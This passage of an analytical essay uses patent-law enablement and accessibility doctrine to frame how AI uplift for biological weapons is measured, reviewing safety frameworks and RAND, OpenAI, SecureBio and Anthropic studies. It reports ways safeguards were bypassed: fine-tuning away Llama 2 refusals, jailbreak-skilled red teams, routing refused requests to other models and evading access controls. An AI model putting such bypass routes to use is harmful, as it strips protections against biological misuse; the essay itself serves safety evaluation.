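The presumption exists for practical reasons. An examiner has no laboratory or expert witnesses, and Foley & Lardner's *Federal Circuit Holds That Prior Art Cited by USPTO Is Presumptively Enabled* quotes the court's view that testing every source would be "onerous, if not impossible". Noonan (2012) adds that the applicant is better placed to show, by experiment or argument, why the earlier description fails.

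According to the legal blog 717 Madison Place, Chief Judge Rader worried at the oral argument about a "cursory outline" that mentioned each element of a claim without credibly explaining how to achieve it. A 2013 decision, In re Morsa, partly addressed this concern. Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit* reports that the court said the presumption is procedural and that an examiner must respond to any non-frivolous argument against it. If a publication is inadequate on its face, the applicant can win by argument alone.

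The presumption saves examiners work, but it isn't a finding that most published methods succeed. An uplift evaluator who adopted it would assume that people could already use whatever was in print, and would underestimate how much the model helps them.

An earlier source can also defeat a patent claim without proving that the invention works, as the Federal Circuit held in Rasmusson v. SmithKline Beecham (2005) and repeated in Impax v. Aventis (2006). An article that explains how to make a skin cream and apply it for eczema could therefore defeat a later claim to that treatment, even if nobody had tested the cream on a patient. This is because the patent statute requires inventors to teach readers how to use an invention but sets no such requirement for earlier publications. As a result, a text that proves too little to support a patent might still block someone else's.

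Readers still need some direction. When the Impax dispute returned to the Federal Circuit in 2008, the judges agreed that an earlier patent was not enabling. The patent covered hundreds or thousands of compounds and several diseases, and its general advice on doses was not enough for a reader to work out a treatment.

### Why one version is enough

Under Amgen, an inventor who claims a whole class has to enable the whole class. An earlier source only has to enable one member to defeat the claim. If someone claims a class of 1,000 glues and an old article taught readers how to make one of them, the article defeats the claim, even if readers didn't know how to make the other 999.

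Judge Prost's opinion in *Agilent Technologies, Inc. v. Synthego Corp.* (2025) applied this rule to gene editing. The CRISPR system uses a guide RNA to lead a protein to the right place in a cell's DNA. Agilent had patented guide RNAs with certain chemical modifications, and its earliest application dated from December 2014. Synthego challenged the patents by citing an application that the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred had filed in August 2014 and later abandoned. Pioneer had described similar modifications, but its examples appeared to be prophetic, meaning that they described experiments that had not been carried out.

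Agilent argued that Pioneer's text theoretically covered "over a quadrillion quadrillion" combinations and didn't identify which would work. It compared this to the trial and error that had made Amgen's patents invalid. The Federal Circuit answered that the only relevant question was whether a skilled person could make and use a guide RNA within Agilent's claims without undue experimentation, not how many combinations the text covered.

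The patent office's board had found that a skilled person could. Applying the Wands factors, it noted that Pioneer had given specific sequences with specific modifications. Chemists had used those modifications for decades to protect RNA in other systems, and experts for both companies agreed that suitable methods of making long RNA molecules were known. CRISPR itself was new and somewhat unpredictable, but researchers had published a lot about it since 2012. The failed tests that Agilent cited involved DNA guides, whereas Agilent's claims covered RNA. The appeals judges concluded that this evidence reasonably supported the board's findings, without weighing it afresh.

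Pioneer's application became public only in 2015, after Agilent's first filing. US law can still treat such an application as prior art from the day it was filed, which helps to settle who was first. But an evaluator judging uplift couldn't include it in a 2014 baseline, because the public couldn't yet read it.

In *Should Abandoned Applications Be Presumed Enabling?* (2025), the patent scholar Dennis Crouch objects to presuming that documents like Pioneer's are enabling. He argues that the presumption made more sense when publishers and editors controlled what appeared in print. Patent applications now become public automatically after 18 months, whatever their technical merit, and language models produce large amounts of plausible text about experiments that nobody has done. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement* (2025), Crouch warns that challengers will be able to search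 this material afterwards and pick out the guesses that happened to be right.

Crouch would be more willing to keep the presumption for examiners, who can't run experiments and whose mistakes applicants can often fix by amending their claims. A company that challenges a granted patent can usually afford to gather evidence. At the appeal hearing, Synthego's lawyer said the presumption "gets us 90% of where we need to go".

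Agilent asked the Supreme Court to reconsider both the presumption and the rule on efficacy. Synthego accused Agilent of using AI to make the case sound more pressing than it was, as Kass (2026) reported in *Synthego Urges Justices To Reject AI Bait In CRISPR Case*. In March 2026, the Court declined to hear the appeal, according to Kass's *High Court Turns Away CRISPR Patent Validity Dispute* (2026).

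Crouch is right that a lucky guess in a long list gives readers little they can use. But Agilent v. Synthego is a poor example of the problem. The board had specific evidence that chemists knew the modifications and how to make them, so Synthego might well have won without the presumption.

### An engine that nobody could build

A patent can also fail because the invention was obvious. To show this, a challenger may combine several sources, and the rules on enablement are looser. Under the USPTO manual, even a description of a device that doesn't work is prior art "for all that it teaches". A skilled reader might take one good idea from it and find the rest elsewhere.

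In Raytheon v. General Electric (2021), the Federal Circuit limited this principle. Raytheon had patented a jet engine with a high ratio of thrust to volume. General Electric challenged the patent with a 1987 NASA report about an imagined engine made of advanced composite materials that engineers didn't yet have. The patent office's board accepted the report because a skilled reader could use it to calculate that the imagined engine would reach the claimed ratio.

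The Federal Circuit reversed the decision because calculating an engine's performance is different from being able to build the engine. If a source doesn't enable the invention by itself, the challenger needs other evidence that a skilled person could have made it, and General Electric hadn't provided any. The same problem can arise in a written test of AI uplift if graders accept a sound plan as proof that someone could carry it out.

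### Online but not accessible

An enabling document must also have been findable. Under the test in Klarquist's digest, a publication counts if skilled people interested in the subject, using reasonable diligence, could have learned that it existed and might be relevant, and then obtained it. Patent lawyers call this public accessibility, and California's frontier AI law uses similar words for a different purpose. A challenger doesn't have to prove that anyone read the document.

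Under this test, a document can count as accessible even if reaching it takes travel and effort. In In re Hall (1986), one catalogued copy of a thesis in one university library was enough. In In re Lister (2009), the Federal Circuit held that a manuscript at the US Copyright Office became accessible once a commercial database let people search for words in its title, even though readers had to travel to the office to see it and weren't allowed to copy it. By contrast, a thesis that only the three members of a student's graduate committee could see did not count in In re Bayer (1978).

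A document can become public without being catalogued or copied. The researchers in In re Klopfenstein (2004) pinned up 14 printed slides at an industry meeting for two and a half days and at a university for less than a day. They didn't ask viewers to keep the contents confidential, and the court treated the slides as a printed publication.

Putting a document on the internet, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee that it counts.

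| Case | Where the document was | How a reader could find it | Publicly accessible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voter Verified (2012) | A well-known website | Searching the site | Yes |
| Suffolk (2014) | An online newsgroup | Browsing newsgroups arranged in a hierarchy | Yes |
| Blue Calypso (2016) | A graduate student's page on a university site | Following a link on that page | No |
| Acceleration Bay (2018) | An online database of technical reports | Browsing by author or year, or using an unreliable search function | No |
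| Jazz (2018) | The US drug regulator's website | Following an official notice of a public meeting | Yes |
| Roku (2025) | RadioShack's website | Browsing a page of remote-control manuals | Yes |

In Blue Calypso, the paper was on a student's web page, and anyone with the address could have opened it. But there was no evidence that a skilled person would have known of the page or that a search engine would have led there, and a related published article didn't cite the paper.

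In both Roku and Acceleration Bay, a reader had to browse a list. The RadioShack page in Roku contained 329 manuals and had no search function, but someone who wanted to know about universal remote controls could still tell that it was the right page and work through it. The technical reports in Acceleration Bay were listed by author, which is little help to someone who knows the subject but has never heard of the author.

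The burden of proof for accessibility also differs from the one for enablement. Murphy (2020) explains that a company challenging a granted patent at the patent office must show a reasonable likelihood that its document was a printed publication. It can then rely on the presumption that the document is enabling. Material from an established publisher is an exception because courts presume it was accessible from its publication date.

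The patent test would therefore give a different baseline from an internet-only group. It includes the single library thesis, which a participant searching online for an afternoon would probably never see. Klarquist also lists a case in which a manual counted as public even though customers could get it only by buying a product for at least $1,385. The test excludes the student's paper in Blue Calypso, but a participant might find such a paper by luck.

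Whether a source counts as findable can also depend on the search tools available. The ruling in Blue Calypso depended partly on the lack of evidence that a search engine would have found the paper. If a student posted a similar paper somewhere just as obscure today, an AI search tool might find it from a description of the problem, and the paper could then count as accessible.

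## Choosing the task, the person and the comparison

An uplift evaluator has to choose a task, recruit people to attempt it and decide what to compare the model with. Two careful teams can report very different uplift for the same model because they chose differently. Judges in patent cases have less to decide, because the claim, the law and the relevant date largely determine what the reader must be able to make, who that reader is and which sources count.

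### One step or the whole job

Measuring the food dye in a soft drink is a common exercise in teaching laboratories. A student dilutes a dye solution of known strength to make a set of standards, measures how much light each one absorbs, and draws a line through the plotted results. The student then measures the drink's absorbance and reads its dye concentration off the line. An evaluator could test people on the dilution arithmetic, on a written plan for the whole exercise, or on the final concentration.

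A model that improves the arithmetic may barely change the final number if most beginners still can't pipette accurately enough to make usable standards.

Evaluators still have good reasons to test single steps. Written answers are easy to collect and grade, and a trial of the whole job needs many participants if few of them succeed. But a gain on one step means little unless readers also know how often people fail at the others. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn calls this the "blocker principle" in *Propaganda or Science* (2023) and says that anyone who wants to restrict models because of bioweapons should show that missing information is a significant obstacle to making such weapons. 1a3orn argues that the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

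1a3orn adds that if missing knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty, a model can remove only that 0.1%. This treats difficulties as amounts that add up, but an attempt has to get past every obstacle, so the success rates multiply. Suppose missing knowledge stops half of all attempts and another obstacle stops 99.9% of the rest. A model that supplies the knowledge doubles the successes, from 5 to 10 in every 10,000 attempts. The risk difference is tiny, as 1a3orn's argument implies, but the risk ratio is 2. Whether five extra successes matter depends on how much harm each could do.

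The pass mark affects the result too. Suppose 4% of the internet-only group measure the dye to within 5% of the true value, and 40% measure it to within 20%. With the model, 8% and 50% do. The strict pass mark gives a risk ratio of 2 and a difference of 4 percentage points, while the loose one gives a ratio of 1.25 and a difference of 10 points. An evaluator who chooses the pass mark after seeing the data can make the model look more or less helpful, so it should be chosen beforehand.

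In biosecurity, evaluators usually use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require skills similar to those needed for a dangerous task. Evaluators must then judge how similar the skills are and what level of success on the harmless task would be worrying. A larger sample makes the measured uplift more precise but does not improve those judgements.

### Whose performance counts

Evaluators have to recruit real people, whereas patent law's person of ordinary skill is a legal fiction. They often start from AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the AI abilities that would lead the companies to add safeguards.

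OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and European rules, sorts models' chemical and biological abilities into three tiers.

| Tier | Person the model helps | What the help achieves | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anyone, including experts | Minimal advantage, or minor help for experts | Public information or search engines |
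| 2 | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| 3 | Expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people | Not stated |

OpenAI defines a "novice" as someone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. That could include a biology graduate, whereas the novices in some laboratory trials had never worked in a wet lab. A model might be very useful to the graduate but useless to a complete beginner, so a trial that found no uplift among complete beginners wouldn't show that the model was below Tier 2. OpenAI also doesn't specify the novice's deadline, budget or equipment, or quantify the "meaningful" help that would put a model in Tier 2.

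The examples narrow the meaning a little. OpenAI lists step-by-step guidance with specific parameters under Tier 1, so detailed instructions alone don't put a model in a higher tier. Under Tier 2, it describes accurate help that resembles talking to a specialist and that a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals.

The Tier 2 wording closely follows the definition of "High" capability in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI (2026) published the newer document, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It announced in August that it would revise the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still lists tests for the High and Critical levels of biological capability.

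Anthropic worded its thresholds similarly in 2025. The lower one concerned significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one concerned state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. The company has since rewritten its policy, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the February version committed the company to classifiers, access controls and security measures for any model that reaches its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do.

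In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind based its threshold on whether a model's help to actors with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. This defines the person by resources instead of education, and the outcome is closer to marginal risk than to uplift. A trial with biology graduates in a well-equipped university laboratory might fit OpenAI's definition of a novice but provide little evidence about someone who couldn't afford such a laboratory.

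A company can apply a threshold without making the comparison that defines it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it treated the model as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It described this as a precaution. Such a classification may be sensible, but it isn't a measurement of uplift.

Time limits can also decide the result. Suppose people need about three hours for a task with a model and about nine without it. In a four-hour trial, most of the model group would finish and most of the internet-only group wouldn't. In a two-day trial, nearly everyone in both groups would finish. The model saves about six hours in both cases, but the short trial is a better guide to attackers who would give up quickly, and the long one to attackers who would keep trying.

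Members of a team can pool what they know, so a model may add less to the team than to its members separately. But one member who can recognize a wrong answer may make the model much more useful to everyone else. A trial of individuals can't show which effect is larger.

### An internet-only group in 2026

The easiest comparison is with people who have no tools. Their scores show what participants already know. If those scores are high, the task is too easy to reveal much about the model. An uplift evaluation still needs an internet-only group.

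A control group without AI is hard to create now that search engines put AI answers above their results. The groups also become more alike when control participants open a chatbot on their phones or when some people in the model group ignore the model.

Suppose the true success rates are 10% without AI and 30% with the model. If a fifth of the internet-only group secretly use the model, that group's success rate rises to 14%. If a quarter of the model group never use it, their rate falls to 25%. The trial then shows a gain of 11 points, although the model adds 20 points for those who use it.

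It is tempting to remove the rule-breakers from the results. But people who cheat may be more resourceful than the rest, or struggling more, and removing them would undo the random assignment. A standard correction keeps everyone and divides the measured gain by the difference in AI use between the groups:

Effect of using the model = (25% − 14%) ÷ (75% − 20%) = 11 ÷ 55 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points

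This works only if the evaluators know who used AI. It also assumes that group assignment affects success only through use of the model, and that rule-breakers used the same model or an equally helpful one. AI answers in search results don't fit these assumptions well, because almost everyone sees them and it is hard to tell how much each person relied on them.

Evaluators can instead supply the computers, turn off AI features in search and record the screens. This keeps AI out of the comparison group but makes the group less realistic, since someone at home in 2026 would normally see AI answers in search results. The AI-free group is right for estimating how much AI in general helps. To estimate what one new model adds for people who already have ordinary search, evaluators should leave the AI answers on.

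OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so it largely avoids this problem, and it doesn't change as search engines do. But evaluators can't give participants the internet of 2021, so they would have to approximate it, for example by excluding newer pages, or ask experts to estimate what people could have done then. With a fixed date, help from any useful paper published since 2021 also counts as uplift from the model, unless evaluators let the internet-only group read that paper.

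The two lower tiers in OpenAI's document can also conflict. A new model might add almost nothing to what a 2026 search engine with AI answers provides, which fits Tier 1, yet enable a novice to do far more than the tools of 2021 allowed, which fits Tier 2. Both descriptions would be accurate. The first comparison shows what this release adds, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release the model. The second shows what AI has added since 2021, which is needed to judge how dangerous the world has become.

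### Older models and downloadable ones

Comparing a new model with the previous one is convenient because the developer already has the earlier results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model to compare against. But small gains can add up across releases. For example, if a company releases five models and each raises the success rate on a task by 4 percentage points, the total increase is 20 points, though each comparison shows only 4.

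| Participants have | Success rate | Gain over previous row | Gain over internet only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 10% | – | – |
| Model A | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Model B | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Model C | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Model D | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Model E | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

If the company has promised to add safeguards when a model brings a gain of 10 points, it would have to add them at model C if it measures the gain against the internet-only group, but it would never have to if it compares each model only with the previous one.

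Chance makes the problem worse. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on each four-point step is roughly 9 to 12 points, so most of the five trials would accurately report "no significant difference" from the previous model. A trial comparing model E with the internet-only group would probably detect the 20-point gain, because its margin of error is about 11 points.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes relative to earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capabilities, but also said the new model remained highly capable. A reader who saw only the comparison with earlier models might conclude that there was little to worry about.

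Developers can't take back freely downloadable models once people have copies, so these models belong in the baseline for the same reason as libraries. But the larger ones need expensive or rented hardware and someone who can set them up, so an evaluator might reasonably include them in the baseline for a trained team and leave them out for a novice working alone.

Some people switch models when one refuses. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform's developer set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. This suggests that a baseline that leaves out other models can overstate what a company achieves by withholding its own. But Céline Gounder points out in *Anthropic report* (2026) that Anthropic didn't name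 the other model or say whether it answered, so outsiders can't judge how good a substitute it was.

Putting downloadable models in the baseline can also bring back the problem of small steps. If each new downloadable model is only slightly better than the best existing one, its developer can say that it adds little, and the model then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. An evaluator can avoid this by also reporting the gain over an older, fixed baseline.

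The downloadable baseline can depend on the model under test. Anthropic reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba extracted more than 151 million exchanges from Claude between May and July 2026, and that the company used such material to train its Qwen models, many of which are downloadable. Anthropic also found in its research that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological abilities even when few of the answers concern biology. The stronger model's safeguards don't carry over. A closed model may therefore raise the downloadable baseline, which would make its successor's uplift look smaller.

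### An expert on the phone

An evaluator might also compare the model with a human specialist. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet, 15% with the model, and 30% with an expert to call. The expert adds 25 percentage points and the model adds 10, so the model provides 40% as much help as the expert. This is close to OpenAI's Tier 2 example.

Without the internet-only group, the evaluator would know that the model is a worse adviser than an expert but not whether it is any better than a search engine. Comparing novices who have the model with experts who work alone has the same weakness. If the novices match the experts, the task may have been easy enough for anyone with a search engine.

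### When the model refuses

A trial with the public version of a model tests its abilities and its safeguards together. If the model refuses every request, the measured uplift may be zero even though the model could answer correctly without its safeguards.

SecureBio dealt with this by testing GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations. One had neither trained refusals nor the separate classifiers that screen conversations, while others had the full safeguards that ordinary users would face. On one benchmark, every version with full safeguards refused every request, so those results couldn't be used to measure the model's capabilities. An early version with only the classifiers turned off rarely refused, which SecureBio considered its most important finding. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that benchmark.

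Testing a model without its safeguards gives a better estimate of what someone could gain by getting around them. Even that estimate may be too low, because better prompts or tools can bring out abilities that testers missed. OpenAI says it treats the result of a single round of such testing as a lower bound for this reason.

Refusals may not remove all the help either, because the user may turn to a weaker model. In another case from its September report, Anthropic found that a researcher studying a dangerous virus had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The company's classifiers guarded its stronger models against this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, and the researcher still had whatever help those could give.

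### Two studies from 2023

*Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) describes the classroom exercise with chatbots. 1a3orn traced the biosecurity citations in a policy paper that argued against releasing the most capable models for download, and concluded that the only evidence, apart from statements by AI companies, was this one "experiment" without a control group.

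Later in 2023, *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models...*, by Gopal and colleagues, described a hackathon in which participants played attackers and questioned two versions of Llama 2, a downloadable model from Meta. One version had its original safeguards, and further training had removed them from the other. The original usually refused, while the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information they were looking for. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well developers had safeguarded the models.

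The hackathon compared a model that refused with one that didn't. This is evidence that people can remove a downloadable model's safeguards and get answers that the safeguards would otherwise block, but it can't show that those answers were better than what the participants could have found with a search engine.

1a3orn's best criticism is that research of this kind would give the same result whether or not chatbots helped a lot. Suppose students would produce a convincing plan 90% of the time if chatbots helped a lot, and 80% of the time if chatbots were no better than a search engine. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing a convincing plan, raise their probability that chatbots help a lot only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%.

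If the students had failed, the same person should have lowered the probability to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or about 33%. A test without a comparison group can be better at ruling out uplift than at establishing it. OpenAI accepts a similar limit on some of its automated tests, which can help show that a model is below a threshold but can't establish that it has crossed one.

1a3orn also criticizes a 2023 statement by Anthropic, whose experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information from its models. The company judged that models without safeguards could speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone, though it thought the effect was probably small at the time. 1a3orn asks whether the experts spent as long searching the internet. If they didn't, they compared what they got from the models after a long effort with their impression of what a search would have found.

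These are sound objections to the studies, but they don't show that the models gave no uplift. 1a3orn also goes too far in suggesting that a model adds no danger if another source could replace it with "only a little inconvenience", because that inconvenience can be much of the work for a novice.

### Five cases without a comparison group

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of scientists who used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. The company doesn't claim they intended harm. Unlike the students in 2023, these scientists were pursuing their own projects, so the cases are better evidence of what people actually ask a model to do.

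On the virologists' platform, Claude's classifier blocked a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, but Claude later helped edit the project's research outputs. The researcher who was limited to weaker models used them for study design, data analysis and writing. In a third case, a customer of a service that resold access to Claude spent about an hour using Opus 5, a stronger model, to draft an entire grant application on how viruses evade immune defences. The other two cases involved computational work on toxins, which the classifier mostly allowed. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from developing known weapons, whereas these users were trained scientists working on new compounds.

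Nobody knows how these scientists would have done without Claude. Anthropic estimated that the researcher with the weaker models had received limited uplift, mostly clerical help, but it based this on reading the exchanges and on what it knew of the models' abilities. The hour spent on the grant application suggests that Claude saved the scientist a lot of time. Measuring how much would require knowing how long the same scientist would have taken with journals, colleagues and other models. That measurement would cover only the speed of writing the application, not whether the laboratory work would succeed.

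The five cases can't show how common such use is either, because Anthropic chose the most notable activity it had found. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases didn't show what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. Another expert, who asked for anonymity, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as scientists in countries where Claude is available.

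Anthropic says the cases are evidence that state-linked researchers in countries of concern evade its access controls to use Claude for work with both peaceful and harmful applications, not evidence of imminent biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude". The details support the evasion claim fairly well. They also help in choosing what to test next, since these scientists wanted help with grant applications, data analysis and the design of new molecules, and a trial of whether novices can follow known instructions would cover almost none of that.

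## Tests of planning and knowledge

Several teams have tested uplift by comparing the plans or answers of people who have a model with those of people who have only the internet. These tests are cheaper and safer than physical trials, but a participant can score well without being able to do any of the work described.

### Fifteen plans at RAND

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

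Four biology experts rated how biologically feasible each plan was, and four security experts rated how feasible it would be for attackers to carry out. Both scales ran from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The experts scored the plans, met for two days to hear the reasons behind the lowest and highest scores, and then scored again. RAND combined the two ratings into one "viability" score.

The four internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and the eight teams with models averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the range RAND called satisfactory.

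Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not help with planning such an attack, but twelve teams are too few to support that conclusion. Based on their published scores, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using a model runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would be considerable, since the twelve plans' scores ranged only from 1.98 to 5.11.

A team's makeup seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams to one scenario, all with models. Two had little experience of biology or of AI, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the best of all. Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of published research, not to the model. Its plan also skipped the two-day meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores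 by more than half a point on average. RAND had no internet-only teams of the same kinds, so nobody can tell how much the models helped or hindered these three.

One of the two models refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines, and the comparison partly measured the model's safeguards. The other answered more readily but slowly, and its users had to check its answers. Their impressions did not reliably match the result. One team said the model had given them the information they needed, but their plan was the worst of the twelve.

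Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, another RAND publication, took the opposite view of newer models.

### OpenAI's 0.88 points

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had access to the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had access to GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five written research tasks, one for each stage of making a weapon, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different agent, so that no participant would learn a complete method.

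A specialist graded the answers for accuracy on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had used the model. With GPT-4, the experts' average score rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Scores for completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI found no sign that the model saved time.

The study doesn't show that experts gain more from GPT-4 than students do, because the two groups also differed in the safeguards they faced. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

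None of the gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. At the usual 5% level, 50 tests of a model that gave no help would produce two or three false positives on average. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so if it counted all 50, a result needed a p-value below 0.001.

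OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction for multiple comparisons. Total accuracy over all five tasks is an obvious measure, and an evaluator who names it in advance as the main outcome does not need to correct for 49 other comparisons. But choosing it after seeing the data, like choosing a pass mark that way, would make the result weaker than its p-value suggests.

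OpenAI also argued that the usual statistical methods are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, but in a safety test a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. The correction makes missed dangers more likely. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test with a significance threshold of 0.05 has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary between people). At a threshold of 0.001, the gain has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

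OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift". The lack of statistical significance doesn't justify "at most", because the test could have missed moderate gains. A confidence interval around the 0.88 would have been more informative.

OpenAI's result is compatible with RAND's, although the two teams drew different conclusions. The studies used different scales and tasks, but a gain of almost one point fits OpenAI's data and is close to the upper end of RAND's interval. Both results are consistent with a modest benefit from 2023 models, but neither study was large enough to establish one.

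### Novices with several models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices with much stronger models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Participants with model access could ask several models the same question and compare the answers. The internet-only participants had to avoid AI answers in their search results.

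The tasks came from eight benchmarks, which are standard problem sets with fixed scoring methods. Ten people from outside science and engineering answered the written questions, alternating between access to models and access to only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did one long coding or design task, either with or without models. The longest task had a 13-hour limit.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. The odds of a correct answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. At 5%, the odds are 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053. At 17.5%, they are 17.5 ÷ 82.5, or 0.21, which is about four times as high. Accuracy itself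 was only about 3.5 times as high (the risk ratio), a difference of about 12 percentage points. This is still a large gain, and chance can't easily explain it.

The novices with models outscored the internet-only group on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a long virology design task, on which they scored 0.534 and the internet-only group scored 0.582. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper for this task, and suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage because participants no longer had to find the paper, only interpret it.

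If they are right, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding information. The evidence is limited, though, because the models had the paper only if they found it themselves, some refused requests, and the instructions to participants left out a required part of one question. A better test would give half the participants the right source for every task and the other half no sources, and would test both groups with and without models.

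### Novices against experts, and against the models

Zhang and colleagues had scores on four of the benchmarks from human experts who worked without AI. The novices with models beat the experts on three. On one of these, a test about handling human pathogens, the novices with models scored 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for the experts and 10.4% for the internet-only novices. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%.

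The time limits in these comparisons favour the novices. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half for the same kind of question. Experts might have done better with that much time, or with a model. The results show that a novice with a model can beat a specialist who has a search engine and less time, but they don't show that the novice is as capable as the specialist.

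The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills such as reading figures and working with DNA sequences, the models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them scored 42.2%. Novices would have done better by copying the best model's answers, but they couldn't tell which answers were best. About half of those with models expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, and when participants with models said they were 100% confident, their average score was only about 45%.

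The pattern reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found some of the exact questions posted online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the benchmark early.

A model's own score can be a poor estimate of what a novice will achieve with it. A company that tests only the model may overstate the uplift to today's novices. It may also understate what they could do after a few months of practice, if they learn when to trust the model.

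Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They take this as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Automated annotators looked for complaints in what participants wrote, and someone who got an evasive answer and moved on might not have complained. The questions also came from tests of scientific knowledge, which a model may treat differently from an open request for help with a weapon.

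### Questions that resist a search

A question that a search engine can answer won't reveal much uplift, so test writers look for questions whose answers depend on experience or on combining several facts.

The best-known example in biosecurity is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its questions cover troubleshooting complicated virology procedures, and some include images. In the multiple-response form, each question has a set of statements, and a participant must judge all of them correctly to score. A random guesser would succeed once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

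In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with only the internet got 5.1% of these questions right, about what guessing would achieve on the shortest ones. Experts got 22.2%, and novices with models got 27.7%. The questions are hard to answer by searching, at least for people who don't already know the field. Even the experts, who could use any online source, usually failed to find the right combination of answers in half an hour.

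Models now easily exceed the expert score. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average, which it gives as 22.1%. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report on tests and risks published with the model) lists scores of 57.4% for that model and 48.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also report models scoring well above expert virologists. These scores are for models working alone, so they don't measure uplift to a person. The threshold is also no longer informative, because a model that just passes it and one that scores twice as high both count as equally notable.

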